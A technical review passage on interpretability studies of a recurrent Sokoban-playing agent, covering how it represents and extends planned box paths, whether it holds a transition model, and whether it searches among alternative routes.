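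Even so, the comparison isn't quite fair, because by the last tick the activations at one square have drawn on information from all over the board, which a probe on a small piece of the raw board has no access to. The scores show that the network has computed much of what is needed to predict its own pushes, but not that it uses the predictions.

The predicted arrows, when drawn on the board, usually form connected paths from particular boxes to particular targets. Some paths have a missing or wrong arrow. Bush and colleagues found fewer mistakes in the box paths than in the agent's own path, where most errors occur in the walking between pushes. They suspect the agent mainly plans routes for boxes and then adds its own movements where it needs them.

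### Steering the agent along a longer route

To test whether the arrows affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In "Agent-Shortcut" levels, the agent has to walk to the region with the boxes. In "Box-Shortcut" levels, three boxes are already next to their targets, and the agent can push the fourth along either route. They designed 25 levels of each type and made 200 by rotating and reflecting them. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route.

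Their edit adds a probe's weight vector to the activations $g$ at a square:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the vector for the value they wanted the square to have. At every step, they added the vector for "never" to every square on the short route. They also added a directional vector to one square, pointing the agent or the box onto the long route, until the agent had made that move. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the whole level by the long route, so edits that only disrupted the agent's play didn't count. For comparison, they made the same edits with vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size.

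| Levels | Vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Shortcut | trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent-Shortcut | random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box-Shortcut | trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box-Shortcut | random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The clearest result is for boxes in layer 3, where random vectors almost never worked. Elsewhere they worked surprisingly often, and in the Agent-Shortcut levels their success rate varied widely between sets, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points. Perhaps almost any disturbance along the short route can sometimes steer the agent away from it. The trained vectors were far more reliable, with standard deviations below 3 points.

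The edit has two parts: "never" vectors that discourage one route and a directional vector that favors the other. When Bush and colleagues left out the "never" vectors, success fell in both kinds of level, and much more in the Agent-Shortcut levels. The 90.1 to 98.8% success rates therefore depend on using both parts, since the directional vector alone has a much weaker effect. Bush and colleagues think that the agent chooses its own path largely by avoiding squares marked "never", and relies less on this when it plans a route for a box.

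They also checked the probes' output after an edit. In their examples, the arrows four steps into the episode followed the long route well beyond the square with the added direction. One would expect this if the edit had changed the plan rather than just the next move.

### The same features on hard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) asked whether such features also control the agent on levels not designed to test this. They used Boxoban's hard set and excluded the first five steps of each episode, when the plan is still forming. Their probes used 192 numbers per square in total, drawn from all three layers.

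The probe for box directions had an F1 score of 86.4, and the probe for the agent's directions scored 72.3. The box-direction probe predicted over 90% of box pushes as early as 50 steps before they happened, in episodes of at most 120 steps.

For the causal test, Taufeeque and colleagues used their minimal edit to raise the probe's score for a different direction and set its scores for the other four classes to zero. The agent followed the new box direction in 49.3% of cases on average. In many of the remaining cases, following it would have made the level unsolvable. For example, the agent might not push a box against a wall if its plan later required moving the box away from that wall.

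To allow for this, they also tried all three alternative directions at each position and counted a success if any of them worked without an obvious deadlock. By this best-case measure, the box edits succeeded 82.5% of the time.

The best-case figure is easier to reach because it allows three attempts. An edit that made the agent move at random would send it in a given direction a quarter of the time, and would succeed at least once in three independent attempts about 58% of the time. Both box results are well above what random movement would give. The average of 49.3% is probably the better guide to how much one edited arrow controls the agent, because it includes the edits that the agent ignored for good reason.

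Edits to the agent's own directions worked only 7.1% of the time on average and 20.7% in the best case. In the Agent-Shortcut levels, edits to nearly the same feature had worked more than 90% of the time.

### Why the two groups disagree about the agent's own path

How well an edit to the agent's internal plan works depends partly on the level. In an Agent-Shortcut level, both routes lead to a solution, so the edit only has to move the agent from one good plan to another. On a hard level, most alternatives to the agent's chosen move waste steps or make the level unsolvable. Taufeeque and colleagues found that they could lock the agent into either of two equally good plans. When they forced a worse plan and then stopped editing, the agent usually worked out a better one and followed it.

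The edits also differ in how much of the board they change. Bush and colleagues marked the whole short route as "never" at every step. Taufeeque and colleagues changed one square and left the rest of the old plan in place, so their test was harder.

In *Path Channels*, Taufeeque and colleagues re-examined the same trained network and found that its channels for agent movement affect the next action only when the agent isn't pushing a box. During a push, the box channels control it instead. The causal test included both kinds of step, so many of the edits to the agent's direction probably could not have worked. In the Agent-Shortcut levels, however, the agent is walking towards the boxes when it has to choose between the routes, so its movement features should affect the choice.

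A smaller difference is in the labels. The 2024 study describes its agent feature as the direction in which the agent leaves a square, whereas Bush and colleagues mainly used the direction in which it enters. Bush and colleagues found the leaving direction moderately harder to read from a single square, which may explain part of the 2024 study's lower F1 score.

No experiment has measured how much each difference contributes. Repeating the hard-level test only on steps where the agent is walking would be a good start. For now, the strong result shows that the planned path can control the agent in favourable conditions, while the weak result is poor evidence that the agent ignores it.

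### Path channels

A probe combines many channels, and some of them may merely correlate with the plan. In *Path Channels*, Taufeeque and colleagues instead examined all 96 channels of the hidden state (32 in each of three layers) one at a time. Many had a simple meaning. In a box-right channel, for example, a high activation at a square means the agent will push a box right from there. The pattern is often shifted by a square or two relative to the board, and the researchers corrected for this.

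Taufeeque and colleagues sorted the channels into seven groups. The causal score in the table is the share of cases in which editing a group's activations made the agent take a different action that the researchers had chosen. They tested this on 10,000 steps.

| Group | Channels | What the activation marks | Causal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | squares from which a box will move in the channel's direction | 86.3% |
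| Agent movement | 10 | squares from which the agent will move in the channel's direction | 53.2% |
| Combined path | 29 | future moves in two or more directions | not reported |
| Grid next action | 4 | the next move, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Pooled next action | 4 | the next move, at every square | 99.7% |
| Entity | 8 | targets, and sometimes boxes or the agent | not reported |
| No label | 21 | no clear pattern | not reported |

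Editing the box-movement and agent-movement channels together gave 88.1%. Taufeeque and colleagues compare these scores with the best-case results of their earlier probes, 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent. The improvement is small for boxes, with overlapping margins of error, but large for the agent's movement. This large improvement supports their view that the probe had put weight on channels that predict the agent's path without controlling it.

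The scores near 100% are weaker evidence of planning than they seem, because these channels hold only the next move, just before the network outputs it. An agent without a plan could also have channels like these.

The box-movement, agent-movement and combined channels make up the 59 "path channels". To test what these contribute, Taufeeque and colleagues set the channels' previous values to zero before each new computation, but let the network compute fresh values from the observation and the other channels. The network could still react to the board but could no longer keep a plan in the path channels from one step to the next. Its solve rate on medium levels fell by 57.6%.

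Erasing the other 37 channels in the same way lowered the solve rate by 10.5%. Because there are 59 path channels, the researchers also erased random sets of 37 of them to match the group sizes, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3%. The agent clearly depends on information that it carries over in the path channels, rather than working out its whole plan again before each move. The ablation alone can't show that this information is a plan. That also requires evidence about what the channels mean and what effect editing them has.

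The network turns the paths into an action in stages. The agent has to stand behind a box to push it, so an agent-down channel copies the path in a box-down channel but shifts it one square up. The agent-movement channels add a path from the agent to the box. The grid-next-action channels then keep only the arrow at the agent's current square, and the pooled channels spread it over the whole grid, where the output layer reads it. After the move, the new observation cancels the arrow the agent just followed.

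This agrees well with Bush and colleagues' guess, based on mistakes in the decoded plans, that the agent plans the box routes first and then builds its own path around them.

### Checks on other networks and by other investigators

People who label channels by hand may see what they hope to see, and results from one network may not hold for others. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore wrote an automatic labelling method and applied it to four more DRC(3,3) networks, trained from different random starting points. The method labels a channel with a given move if the channel's activation ranks a random square where that move will happen above a random square where it won't more than 95% of the time.

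All four networks had path channels, with 21 to 28 for boxes and 6 to 8 for the agent. These counts are rough, because the method used to find the channels had an F1 score of only 73.7 against the researchers' hand labels on the original network. Still, the counts suggest that this kind of network regularly learns this kind of plan, though other architectures might represent a plan quite differently.

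AI research agents have also checked the work of Bush and colleagues. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) used it to test whether AI systems can do research without a score to guide them. Their system, Station, runs six language-model agents that propose experiments, share results and build on one another's findings. Du and Chung gave the agents a trained Sokoban player, its environment and the question of whether the player forms internal plans. The agents had no web access and did not receive the original results.

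Du and Chung split the original findings into 11 parts: four about probing, four about how plans develop and three about interventions. Over three runs, Station recovered 8.33 of them on average, or 75.8%. It did best on the probing results and had more trouble turning the features into successful interventions. Two other research systems, given the same question and the same experiment time, recovered between 6.1% and 19.2%.

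This is modest evidence about the Sokoban agent, because Chung was also one of Bush's co-authors and a language model judged whether each finding matched. The original paper came out in 2025, so it may have been in the models' training data, though recall alone can't easily explain why the other systems did so badly with similar models. Those systems chose unsuitable features to probe early on, which held back the rest of their work. Researchers who look for the wrong kind of plan can easily conclude that an agent has none.

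### A map of directions instead of a list of moves

Bush and colleagues rejected the idea that their agent keeps a numbered list of its next ten actions. They think their probes for those actions did slightly better than probes on the raw board only because the map of arrows gives some information about what the agent will do soon.

The rejection applies only to lists that a linear probe can read. A network could in principle store a list nonlinearly, and a failed linear probe can't rule that out. But a hidden list seems unnecessary, since the path channels lead to the next action without one. Taufeeque and colleagues found only the first entry of a numbered list in their network, in the channels for the next action.

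A map with one arrow per square differs most clearly from a sequence of actions where paths cross. If the agent is about to push one box right through a square and will later push another box down through the same square, the map can hold only the first push.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network avoids this problem by using separate channels for the near and the more distant future. Short-term channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and long-term channels cover about 10 to 50. Seven of the 20 box-movement channels are long-term. In the example, a long-term channel holds the later push down while a short-term channel holds the push right. The short-term right channel suppresses the short-term down channel at that square. Once the agent has pushed right, the suppression ends, and the arrow for the push down moves from the long-term channel to the short-term one. The researchers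 saw this transfer for every direction except up.

The channels therefore encode only a coarse order, separating moves the agent will make soon from those it will make later. They don't number the moves, so if the agent will push two boxes much later, the long-term channels can contain both routes without indicating which box goes first.

How the agent chooses the order of the boxes is still unclear. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, turns to a second and then comes back to the first, which saves walking. Taufeeque and colleagues say their account doesn't explain how or when the network switches between boxes. Their 2024 probes for the next box and the next target had little causal effect, so nobody has yet found a part of the network that decides which box comes next.

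## Whether the agent has a model of its environment

A path from a box to a target is only useful if the box can follow it, so an agent that constructs such paths needs to know something about what a push does. The DRC agent's training never required it to predict a board, but Taufeeque and colleagues found part of a transition model in its weights. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent that is good enough at a wide range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, however it was trained.

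These results support different claims, because "the agent has a model" can mean several things:

- *A model can be inferred from behaviour.* Someone who knows only what the agent would do in each situation could work out how the environment responds to actions.
- *The network represents a model.* Its weights or activations contain this information in a form that researchers can locate.
- *The agent runs a model.* Before it acts, it uses the information to compute what would follow from actions it has not yet taken.

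An agent can satisfy one of these without the others. The lookup-table agent in the corridor goes right whenever the left door is locked. An observer who knows that the agent always takes the best route could infer that a locked door blocks the way, even though the table contains no predictions. A network might also represent how boxes move but never use this information to choose an action.

The claims therefore need different evidence. Records of the agent's choices can support the claim about behaviour. To show that a network represents a model, researchers must examine its weights or activations. To show that it runs the model, they must also trace the computation that leads to a move and check that changing an intermediate step changes the result.

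### How the kernels extend a path

The DRC agent stores its plan in path channels, where an activation at a square marks a future move from that square. Plan extension kernels, which are sets of convolution weights, lengthen these paths. If a kernel's only large weight is for the left-hand neighbour, every square receives its left-hand neighbour's activation, so the whole pattern moves one square to the right.

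Let $h(x)$ be the activation of a box-right channel at square $x$ in a row, with $x$ increasing to the right. In their ideal form, the forward and backward kernels compute

$$h_{\text{forward}}(x) = w\,h(x-1), \qquad h_{\text{backward}}(x) = w\,h(x+1)$$

where $w$ is a positive weight. The forward kernel extends a path from a box. If the agent pushes the box right from square $x-1$, the box lands on $x$ and may continue right from there. The backward kernel extends a path from a target. If the plan needs a box to go right from $x+1$, the box has to reach $x+1$ first, and a push from $x$ would bring it there. The kernels for the other three directions shift activations up, down or left in the same way.

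The kernels need a starting point. Weights in the encoder, which respond to objects in the image, activate a few squares ahead of a box and a few squares leading up to a target. Suppose six squares are in a row, with a box on square 2 and a target on square 6. The box has to move right from squares 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the encoder has marked squares 2 and 5 and $w = 1$, a single update completes the path:

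| Box-right channel | 1 | 2 (box) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already active | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Forward kernel adds | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Backward kernel adds | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stopping signals add | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The real network also passes these sums through gates and has several channels for each direction. Taufeeque and colleagues found the forward and backward patterns by averaging over many kernels, most of which individually had a shifted version of the pattern or one with an extra square or two. The averaged kernels of four other separately trained networks had the same structure.

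Other kernels handle turns by carrying activation from one direction's channel to another's. A box that moves right from a square can next move down from the square to its right, so a forward turn kernel can carry activation from a box-right channel to a box-down channel, one square to the right. The weights for turns are smaller than those for going straight, so a path usually turns only when it can't continue in the same direction.

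Without the stopping signals in the table, the path would extend onto the target at one end and past the box at the other. Taufeeque and colleagues observed this overrun when they applied the kernels alone to a finished path in a box-right channel. In the working network, negative contributions from the encoder and from channels that mark targets cancel the overrun. Walls also produce negative activations.

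To test what the negative values do, the researchers built a level in which a path runs into a wall, and forced the activations at the wall squares to be positive. The network then drew a path straight through the wall. The kernels only shift activations, so the rule that a wall blocks a box comes from the negative values. These values also help the network abandon a path that leads nowhere.

### What a full transition model would add

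A transition model for Sokoban takes a whole board and one of the player's four actions. If the player moves right into a box and the square beyond is free, the model returns a board with both player and box one square further right. If the square beyond is a wall, the model returns the same board. The kernels and stopping signals do only part of what a transition model does.

| | Transition model | Kernels and stopping signals |
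|---|---|---|
| Input | any board and any action | paths drawn so far and the current board |
| Output | the complete next board | a longer path |
| A push moves a box one square | yes | yes |
| Walls block boxes | yes | yes, through negative activations |
| The player must stand behind the box | yes | not part of the shift |
| An earlier push changes what is possible later | yes, when applied repeatedly | no updated board to check against |

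The most important thing missing from the DRC agent is a prediction of the next board. Suppose one box stands in a corridor that another box has to pass through. A planner with a transition model can predict the board after the first box is pushed away, and there the corridor is open. The DRC agent draws its paths over the current board, where the first box is still in the way. The network may handle such cases another way, but nobody has found a predicted board inside it on which the box has already moved.

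The network also has no component that takes an arbitrary board and action and returns the result. A more limited query is possible. In one experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two unfinished paths into the network's memory, and it extended both, so it can extend paths it did not produce itself. The network applies the same weights at every square, so they encode where a push would take a box even if the agent would never make that push.

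The DRC agent represents part of a transition model and, in a limited sense, runs it. Before acting, the network works out a chain of squares for a box to pass through, and changing the wall signals changes the chain. Taufeeque and colleagues claim only "part of a learned transition model", which seems right. They have not explained the whole network, so it may contain a fuller model.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

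Richens and colleagues use an agent's policy and goals to find its model of the environment, without examining the agent's internals. This reverses planning, which uses a model and a goal to find a policy.

The environment is assumed to have finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent is assumed to be able to get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state, follows a deterministic policy and receives a goal as an input. A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. Several simple goals can form a sequence, and the depth of a goal is the number of simple goals in its sequence. A goal can also consist of alternatives joined by "or".

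The agent doesn't have to be perfect, but for every goal $\psi$ of depth at most $n$ it has to satisfy

$$q(\psi) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,q^*(\psi)$$

Here $q(\psi)$ is the probability that the agent achieves the goal from its starting state, and $q^*(\psi)$ is the highest probability any policy could reach. The failure rate $\delta$, between 0 and 1, is the largest fraction of $q^*(\psi)$ by which the agent may fall short. If the best possible agent succeeds 80% of the time and $\delta = 0.1$, this agent has to succeed at least 72% of the time.

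Let $p$ be the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. The theorem states that for $n > 1$ the agent's policy determines an estimate $\hat p$ whose error has the limit

$$|\hat p - p| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The bound shrinks as the agent masters deeper goals and grows as it fails more often. Even an agent with a high failure rate must have an accurate model if it fails no more often than that on deep enough goals. When $\delta$ is small and $n$ is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as $\delta/\sqrt{n} + 1/n$. The estimate can still have a large relative error for rare transitions, so an imperfect agent may know little about them.

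### The extraction algorithm on one transition

For example, an agent might be in a corridor of six squares without doors. Moving right from square 3 takes it to square 4 with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves it on square 3. All other moves work normally. A researcher who doesn't know this probability wants to recover it from the agent's policy.

The researcher places the agent on square 5 and gives it a goal with two alternatives. In both, the agent has to try moving right from square 3 ten times, walking back whenever it has left the square. It achieves the goal if it

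- moves right first, and at most $k$ of the ten attempts then succeed, or
- moves left first, and more than $k$ of them succeed.

The first move is in effect a bet on how many attempts will succeed. The agent can't influence the outcomes, so it should pick the more likely alternative. The number of successes follows a binomial distribution, which gives these probabilities:

| $k$ | At most $k$ successes | More than $k$ successes | Best first move |
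|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.850 | left |
| 6 | 0.350 | 0.650 | left |
| 7 | 0.617 | 0.383 | right |
| 8 | 0.851 | 0.149 | right |

The researcher increases $k$ until the first move changes from left to right. For a perfect agent this happens at $k^* = 7$, and the algorithm returns

$$\hat p = \frac{k^* - \tfrac12}{10} = 0.65$$

The estimate is 0.05 too low. Each attempt counts as two steps of the goal and the opening move counts as one, so the depth is 21. At that depth, the theorem's bound on the error is 0.145. With 100 attempts, the same procedure would give an estimate of 0.695.

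An imperfect agent may switch at a different point. With $\delta = 0.4$, it is allowed to move left at $k = 7$, because 0.383 is more than 60% of 0.617. It then has to switch at $k = 8$, and the estimate becomes 0.75. The researcher needs only the agent's opening move for each $k$, so the agent never has to make the ten attempts.

An agent that cares only about the next step has to know which action is best, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues call an agent myopic if all its goals concern the state right after its first action. They prove that even a perfect myopic agent's policy places no limits on what the transition probabilities could be. Suppose that moving left and moving right are equally likely to reach a desired square. Either choice is then optimal whether that probability is 0.1 or 0.9, so the probability can't be inferred from the agent's choice.

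### Why carrying a model is different from running one

The theorem shows that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment, but it does not restrict how the agent computes its choices. For the corridor, a programmer could write a table that lists "left" for $k$ up to 6 and "right" from 7 on. Anyone could recover an estimate of 0.65 from this table, although an agent that only looks up entries in it simulates nothing. Richens and colleagues likewise say they prove that a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it for planning.

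A table covering every deep goal in a large environment would be enormous, so a capable agent of limited size probably computes many of its choices from something more compact. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on how much the agent can store, about which the theorem makes no assumption. Even a compact computation might not go through future states one by one.

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction algorithm on agents they already knew had models. The agents learned an explicit model from random steps in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, then planned with it. A simplified version of the algorithm used only the agents' choices. For agents that had seen 10,000 steps, its average error fell from 0.066 at goal depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 600. For agents that had seen 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, presumably because their own models were poor.

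Each agent failed completely on some goals. This violates the theorem's assumption, so the method works under weaker conditions than the proof requires. The experiments do not test whether a model-free agent acquires a model.

The theorem doesn't apply to the DRC agent either. It always pursues the same reward, so nobody can give it the bets the algorithm needs. Sokoban also violates the theorem's assumption that every state is reachable from every other, because a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out. Evidence that the agent has a model therefore has to come from inside the network.

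Richens and colleagues argue that evidence from interventions may be circular, because researchers who assume that a network will respond sensibly to edits of its internal representation are nearly assuming that it already has a causal model. The objection is fair if researchers take the response for granted. In the Sokoban studies, however, the researchers measured the response, and the edits could fail, as edits to the "next box" feature mostly did.

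Probing an agent's internals also helps when the agent plays badly. The agent may have an accurate model of its environment but plan poorly with it, in which case a probe could detect the model even if the agent's choices don't reveal it.

The later paper *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to some environments that the agent sees only in part. But if every state looks the same to the agent, the best policy may not depend on the transition probabilities, in which case nobody can recover them from the policy. The paper also points out that the goals in the original proof don't require the agent to move around intelligently. As in the corridor, the agent only has to judge which of two events is more likely.

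### Certifying one transition at a time

The theorem requires a single limit on the agent's failure rate across all goals up to some depth, which real agents are unlikely to achieve. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that a suboptimal deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and the goal will exceed any such limit on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore test an agent's knowledge of one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition's probability.

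Their test offers the agent a choice between exactly $r$ successes in $n$ attempts and exactly $r+1$. If $p$ is again the transition's true probability, a perfect agent prefers $r$ when

$$p \le \frac{r+1}{n+1}$$

The switching points are evenly spaced, so each choice narrows down the probability. In the slippery corridor with ten attempts, the agent prefers 7 successes to 6, since 0.7 is more than 7/11, but it also prefers 7 to 8, since 0.7 is less than 8/11. The estimate is the midpoint between 7/11 and 8/11, about 0.68. For a transition that passes the test, the error is at most

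$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,p(1-p)$$

where $\delta$ is now the failure rate on these particular goals and has to be below 0.5. This limit is tighter than the one from Richens and colleagues when $\delta$ is small and $n$ is moderate. It doesn't shrink to zero as $n$ grows, however. With $\delta = 0.1$ and a true probability of 0.7, the second term stays at about 0.026.

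Researchers can use this test only if they already know the transition's true probability or have a good estimate of it. The agent's choices imply a range for that probability, and the transition passes only if the true value lies within the range. If an agent acted as if the probability were 0.4, its choices would imply a range of about 0.36 to 0.45, and the transition would fail. Researchers can therefore use the method to check an agent in a known environment, but not to learn how an unknown environment works.

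Lu and colleagues report much smaller errors for transitions that passed the test than for untested ones, but this is to be expected because the test removes transitions on which the agent's choices disagree with the truth. Their maze experiment is more informative. In a maze with 625 states, they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. The agent took nearly optimal routes to the key and the door, but in the pen and paper task it moved erratically and often got stuck in loops. These agents also planned with an explicit learned model, so the experiment shows that such a model can be reliable in some places and poor in others.

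Failing a test does not prove that an agent lacks the knowledge, because the agent may have planned badly. Looking for a model that makes the agent's behaviour seem sensible is not enough either. Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent performs badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model under which the same behaviour looks good.

### Explicit models that do not predict the board

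An explicit model, such as MuZero's, doesn't have to predict the next board. The DRC agent doesn't predict it either, so that can't be the main reason for saying the agent falls short of having a model.

Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gives a general account of such models. It uses the Bellman update, a backup like the one in value iteration, but for a fixed policy $\pi$ instead of the best action. For a function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, the update is

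$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big]$$

Two models, each with its own $R$ and $T$, are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they produce the same updates for every policy and function in those sets.

Such a model can be wrong about where an action leads. In the earlier corridor with both doors open, squares 2 and 5 are each one move from an exit, and both have a value of 1. Moving left from square 3 leads to square 2, but a model that predicted square 5 would give the same update, $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. The mistake would matter for a function that gave the two squares different numbers, so a larger set of functions allows fewer errors. If the sets contain all policies and all functions, the model has to match every reward and transition probability.

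Grimm argues that the value equivalence principle helps explain the success of MuZero and several related systems. A model's limited capacity is better used to represent what matters for planning than to reproduce every detail. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that value-equivalent models can ignore parts of the environment unrelated to the task.

Models, even explicit ones, differ in how much of the environment they represent. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses "world model" for any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. The DRC agent easily meets this definition, but so would a network that only represented where the walls are. It is more useful to ask which consequences an agent can predict, and for which actions, than to ask whether it has a world model.

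MuZero has a clear advantage over the DRC agent in this respect, because a planner can use MuZero's dynamics function to simulate any series of moves, while the DRC agent's kernels only extend paths. Value equivalence also doesn't justify every gap in what the kernels represent. A Sokoban model can leave out the colour of the walls without affecting any value, but if it leaves out that a moved box now blocks a corridor, it may assign a high value to a position that can no longer be solved.

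## Whether the agent searches among alternative plans

Search requires an agent to evaluate the predicted outcomes of several complete or partial plans and choose the best. The plan extension kernels lengthen a path, but an agent could extend a single path to a target without comparing it with any other. Researchers have disagreed about whether the DRC agent searches in this sense.

Bush and colleagues describe a process that resembles parallel bidirectional search, which works forward from the start and backward from the goal until the two halves meet. "Parallel" means that the agent extends several paths at once. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues reported with low confidence that their copy of the agent does not search. Four of that study's seven authors then traced the process through the network's weights in *Path Channels*, and their account is much closer to Bush and colleagues'. Adrià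 Garriga-Alonso is an author of all three papers, so the differing accounts do not come from entirely separate groups.

### Paths that grow, meet and disappear

Bush and colleagues decoded the box arrows tick by tick or step by step, in levels they designed to make the paths easy to follow. In some levels a path grows forward from a box until it reaches a target. In others it grows backward from a target, and sometimes two partial paths meet in the middle. Several paths can grow during the same tick because a convolution updates every square of the board at once. A\* can't do this because it explores one state at a time.

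The levels in which a path disappears are more relevant here, because a growing path doesn't show that the agent compares anything. In one of them, the arrows after the first tick lead a box down a corridor to a nearby target. This route would fail because the agent couldn't get to the left of the box inside the corridor to push it right, and the box would cut the agent off from another box and target. Over the next few ticks, a longer route that avoids the corridor replaces these arrows. In another level, the arrows lead two boxes to the same target for the first three ticks, although one of them can't reach any other target. By the fifth tick, the other box has a path to a different target.

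Bush and colleagues take such changes as evidence that the agent evaluates its plans. They give five examples of each pattern and describe the evidence as qualitative, so it is unclear how often the agent corrects a bad route. It is also unclear how much prediction a correction needs. If the square behind a box is a wall, the agent can't push the box, and a network can detect this from the neighbouring squares without predicting any of the rest of the route.

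A rule this simple can't explain the second example, because the conflict depends on which targets each box can reach. But the agent doesn't always resolve such conflicts. Taufeeque and colleagues found a level in which it tries indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target.

Bush and colleagues also removed the player from the board. The network still formed paths between boxes and targets, even though nothing could move the boxes. In some of these levels the finished path later vanished, and they could not explain why. The experiment suggests that the network has a general procedure for connecting boxes with targets. Since the procedure runs without a player, it can't depend on checking whether the player can reach the box.

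### The failed value probe and the comparison with A\*

The 2024 conclusion that the agent doesn't search rests on two negative results. For one, Taufeeque and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the critic's output, which is the agent's estimate of its future reward. They measured success by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the critic's output that a probe accounts for.

| Input to the probe | $R^2$, depending on the layer |
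|---|---|
| All squares of a layer | 97.7–99.7% |
| The average of each channel over the board | 95.2–99.5% |
| One square | 41.0–79.2% |

The researchers inspected the single-square probe's output on the board and did not find different values along different paths, a pattern that might have appeared if the network stored a separate value for each plan. Probes on the channel averages do almost as well as probes on the whole layer, even though the averages contain no information about position. The researchers think that these probes indirectly count the squares the agent still has to step on. Each step carries a penalty, so this count nearly determines the value.

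This is good evidence that the critic's estimate applies to the agent's plan as a whole, but weaker evidence that the agent does not compare plans. The researchers trained the probe to reproduce one particular number, and a network could compare two routes using a different quantity, on a different scale, that the probe was not trained to detect.

For the other result, they compared the number of thinking steps the agent needed to solve each level with the number of states A\* expanded on the same level. A\* expands a state when it generates that state's successors. The two counts were only weakly related, which suggests that the agent doesn't work like A\*, at least not with the heuristic used in the comparison.

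The number of states A\* expands depends heavily on its heuristic. In the corridor with the locked left door, A\* expands squares 3, 2, 4 and 5 if the heuristic ignores locks, but only squares 3, 4 and 5, one for each move in the solution, if it accounts for the lock. In *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026) trained a network to guide a variant of A\* on puzzles that included Sokoban. They count a training problem as fully solved when the search expands exactly as many states as the plan has moves, because the heuristic is then good enough that the search doesn't need to explore alternatives. If the DRC agent has learned a better heuristic than the sum of distances, levels that are hard for A\* may be easy for the agent.

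Parallel search would also weaken the relation. A\* takes longer when there are more alternatives, because it expands them one by one. A network that extends every path at once would take longer mainly when the paths are long. Taufeeque and colleagues did find that levels that need more thinking steps tend to have longer optimal solutions. They acknowledge that the agent might search with a different heuristic, which is presumably why their confidence is low.

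### Backtracking from a wall

*Path Channels* (Taufeeque et al.) describes how the network abandons and chooses among the paths it extends from boxes and targets. The extension kernels shift negative activations just as they shift positive ones, so if a path runs into a wall, the negative activation there spreads back along the path and weakens it.

The researchers followed this process in a level of 20×20 squares. One path starts at the target and grows upward in a box-down channel, since a box that moves down has to come from above. At a junction, the path could turn into a box-right channel, but it continues upward because the kernels favor straight lines. When it meets a wall, it turns into the box-right channel, which leads to a second wall.

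At this second wall, a strong negative activation appears in the box-right channel and spreads back towards the junction. The box-down activation at the junction weakens, and the turn it had suppressed becomes active. A path then grows along the new route until it meets the one coming forward from the box. When the researchers made the negative activations at the wall positive in this level, the network drew a path through the wall instead of backtracking.

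The researchers also tested backtracking across 512 levels. They looked for cases in which a planned square lost more than half its activation in one step, just after a neighbouring square's activation had become negative. Making the neighbour's activation positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for the long-term path channels and 48.9% for the short-term ones.

Activations in the short-term channels also become negative when another direction suppresses them, or when the network avoids a push that would make the level unsolvable. The test included those cases, so the lower figure doesn't mean that backtracking fails half the time. The result for the long-term channels is fairly strong evidence that the negative values cause the network to drop parts of a path, but it doesn't show how often the network then finds a better one.

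A conventional depth-first search backtracks using a list of junctions where it can still try another option. No one has found such a list in the DRC agent, and the agent may not need one. The turn kernels keep sending activation to the rejected turn, so that turn becomes active once the stronger direction has weakened. The wall stays in the image, so its negative signal returns at every tick and makes the network less likely to draw the same path again.

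### Two equally good routes

Backtracking lets the agent replace a path that fails, but the agent could still be repairing a single plan. To test whether the network also chooses between workable paths, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level where two equally good routes connect a box to a target. The agent can push the box down and then right, or right and then down.

| Tick, counted from the start of the level | What the box channels contain |
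|---|---|
| 2nd | Both routes are visible, and the box's square has similar activations for down and right. |
| 3rd to 5th | The straight and turn kernels extend both routes from the box and from the target. |
| 6th | Down suppresses right at the box's square. |
| 7th and 8th | The kernels continue to extend the chosen route, and the other one fades. |

The weights between the short-term channels explain how the agent settles on one direction at each square. Each direction strengthens itself and weakens the other three, so a small advantage grows until one direction remains. Researchers call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. It doesn't affect the long-term channels, so they can keep a later path through the same square.

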